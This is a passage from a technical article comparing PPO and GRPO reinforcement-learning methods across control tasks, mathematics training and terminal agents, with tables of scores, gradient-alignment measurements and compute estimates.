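Small policies also let Wei and colleagues measure alignment and noise directly. At fixed points in training, they estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes and compared gradients from smaller batches with it. The formula predicted the cosines with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's from update 500 onward, and heavy bootstrapping lowered it further as training went on. PPO had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic reduced alignment without reducing noise.

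These measurements explain why the crossovers move in the direction they do, but a more accurate gradient does not guarantee faster learning. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) found that the better-performing configurations on Reacher, a control task, used worse gradient estimates. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) measured the same cosine for PPO on simulated robots. With the usual 2,000 or so samples per update, the estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, sometimes even negatively, but the robots kept improving. The critic reduced the noise only a little, but agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward, so a small difference in cosine can evidently matter a great deal over thousands of updates.

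Wei and colleagues did not measure alignment or noise scale in their language-model runs. Those runs used AdamW and somewhat stale samples, both of which make the cosine a less reliable predictor of progress.

### GRPO in classical control

De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, had already compared GRPO with PPO on the kind of task PPO was designed for: CartPole (balancing a pole), Acrobot, MountainCarContinuous, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with ten seeds per configuration. PPO did substantially better than GRPO and several simpler critic-free baselines on every task except CartPole, where it often reached the maximum score and then collapsed. The researchers suspect more tuning would have prevented the collapse. They conclude that long tasks need a critic.

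The setup put GRPO at a disadvantage, though. A language model can answer the same prompt eight times, but the episodes in each group here started from different random positions, so a high return might only reflect an easy start. This may be why groups of eight beat larger ones. GRPO also updated less often, because PPO trained after every 128 steps and GRPO only after whole episodes. With eight parallel environments and HalfCheetah's standard 1,000-step episodes, a budget of a million steps gives PPO about 977 batches and GRPO 125.

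The third handicap was that GRPO assigned the same advantage to every action in an episode, although most of these environments give rewards during the episode. None of the critic-free methods learned HalfCheetah without a discount. GRPO learned it with a discount of 0.9, and de Oliveira and colleagues attribute the failure without one to HalfCheetah's lack of early termination. In other environments, bad episodes end early, which makes them easier to distinguish from good ones.

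Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, corrected the uneven credit without bringing back a critic. Each action is judged only by the rewards that follow it, and the baseline is the group's average of those later rewards at the same time step. They kept the rest of PPO and trained every run for 200 iterations:

| Parallel rollouts | HalfCheetah, group baseline | HalfCheetah, PPO | LunarLander, group baseline | LunarLander, PPO |
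|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 | 74 | 118 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 736 | 76 | 158 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 | 170 | 158 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 | 257 | 201 |

PPO was better with four rollouts and worse with 128, and Wei and colleagues later found the same pattern. A critic is therefore unnecessary on HalfCheetah if the group is large and each action is credited only with the rewards that follow it. *GR2PO* (2026) also studies group baselines for robot control with rewards at every step.

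This remedy does little for language models with an outcome reward. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in a response has the same return, so averaging by position gives nearly the group mean again. Finer credit assignment then requires something else, such as a critic, extra samples or repeated states.

The two HalfCheetah experiments also gave different results for bootstrapping. De Oliveira and colleagues found it essential, while in Scale's version it made almost no difference at the lighter settings. The number of updates may explain this difference too, because in de Oliveira's 2025 study PPO without bootstrapping also had to wait for complete episodes before updating. Scale's episodes were at most 200 actions long, and all its methods made the same number of updates.

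### Mathematics and terminal agents

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. These are the average scores on five tests, over three training seeds. Before this training, the model scored 20.0.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
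| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The best version of PPO leads GRPO by 2.7 points with four rollouts and by 1.9 with 16. With 1,024 and 4,096 rollouts, GRPO matches the two more lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO and beats the heavily bootstrapped one. The heavily bootstrapped version gains the least from larger batches, as the account of alignment predicts.

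At the smallest batch size, GRPO is also limited by its tiny groups, because its four rollouts are two responses to each of two problems. The untrained model solved about 15% of held-out problems. If it had that chance on every problem, the rewards would match within both pairs in about 55% of batches. All advantages in those batches would be zero, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. PPO can learn from such a batch because its critic's predictions rarely equal the rewards exactly. PPO's lead at four rollouts therefore partly reflects how poorly GRPO works with such small groups.

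The critics received the reference answer and a solution, which the policy did not, but this made little difference to the policy's performance. With $\alpha=1.5$, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems and 0.3 on the five tests. The two critics were nearly identical near the start of a response, so the extra information improved predictions mostly after the policy had made its main choices.

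The terminal agents type commands into a sandboxed computer, and hidden tests grade the final state of the machine. Each score is the average of the results on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite. Before training, the model scored 18.0.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

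PPO leads by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, but all three methods are within 0.6 points of each other at the largest. SAO's lead over GRPO at 128 rollouts fits this pattern. GRPO also needed more rollouts to catch up here than in mathematics, where it matched the lighter versions of PPO at 1,024 and 256 rollouts.

This evidence is weaker than the mathematics results. Each cell comes from a single training run, and the standard errors cover only repeated evaluations, not variation between training runs. At 512 rollouts, PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ had the best benchmark score, but on 500 held-out training tasks it scored 62.3, behind $\alpha=0.5$ at 66.6 and barely ahead of GRPO at 61.5. The critic also received the grading tests and the target state, and Wei and colleagues did not test a critic without this information on these tasks. They used only one starting model in each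 domain, mathematics and terminal work.

They also did not run PPO with $\lambda=1$ on a language model, so the control result doesn't show whether critics helped the language models as baselines or through bootstrapping. In mathematics, $\alpha=0.5$ beat $\alpha=1.5$ by 1.5 and 0.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes. This is only weak evidence that some bootstrapping helped, because neither gap exceeds twice its standard error.

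### The price of a critic

A critic reduces total compute only if it saves more on rollouts than its training uses. Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time that an efficient implementation of each run would need. On the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and needed 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. At 2,048 rollouts, where the scores were level, GRPO needed 18 to 29% less compute than the two versions of PPO.

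The figure of 91 excludes the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared by all the PPO runs. A single PPO run would therefore use about 141 GPU-hours including pretraining, still well under half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also exclude the processors that run the sandboxes. This processing increases with the number of rollouts, so including it would favour small batches and therefore PPO. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with 4,096.

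These comparisons depend on how long the runs lasted. Every mathematics run made 800 updates, so the runs with four rollouts per update trained on 3,200 responses and those with 4,096 trained on about 3.3 million. GRPO therefore had more data as well as larger batches in the runs where it improved. Wei and colleagues kept the policy's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ throughout.

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Runs with batches of 512 to 8,192 responses per update learned about equally fast for the same total number of responses. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same score. Under their rule, going from four rollouts to 4,096 would require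 a learning rate 32 times as high, but that range is far wider than the one over which the rule worked.

PPO and GRPO had the same learning rate and number of updates, so the comparison at each batch size is fair for those settings. But many small steps average out noise much as one large batch does, without removing bias in the update direction. With a lower learning rate and more updates, GRPO might therefore match PPO at smaller batch sizes than these experiments suggest.
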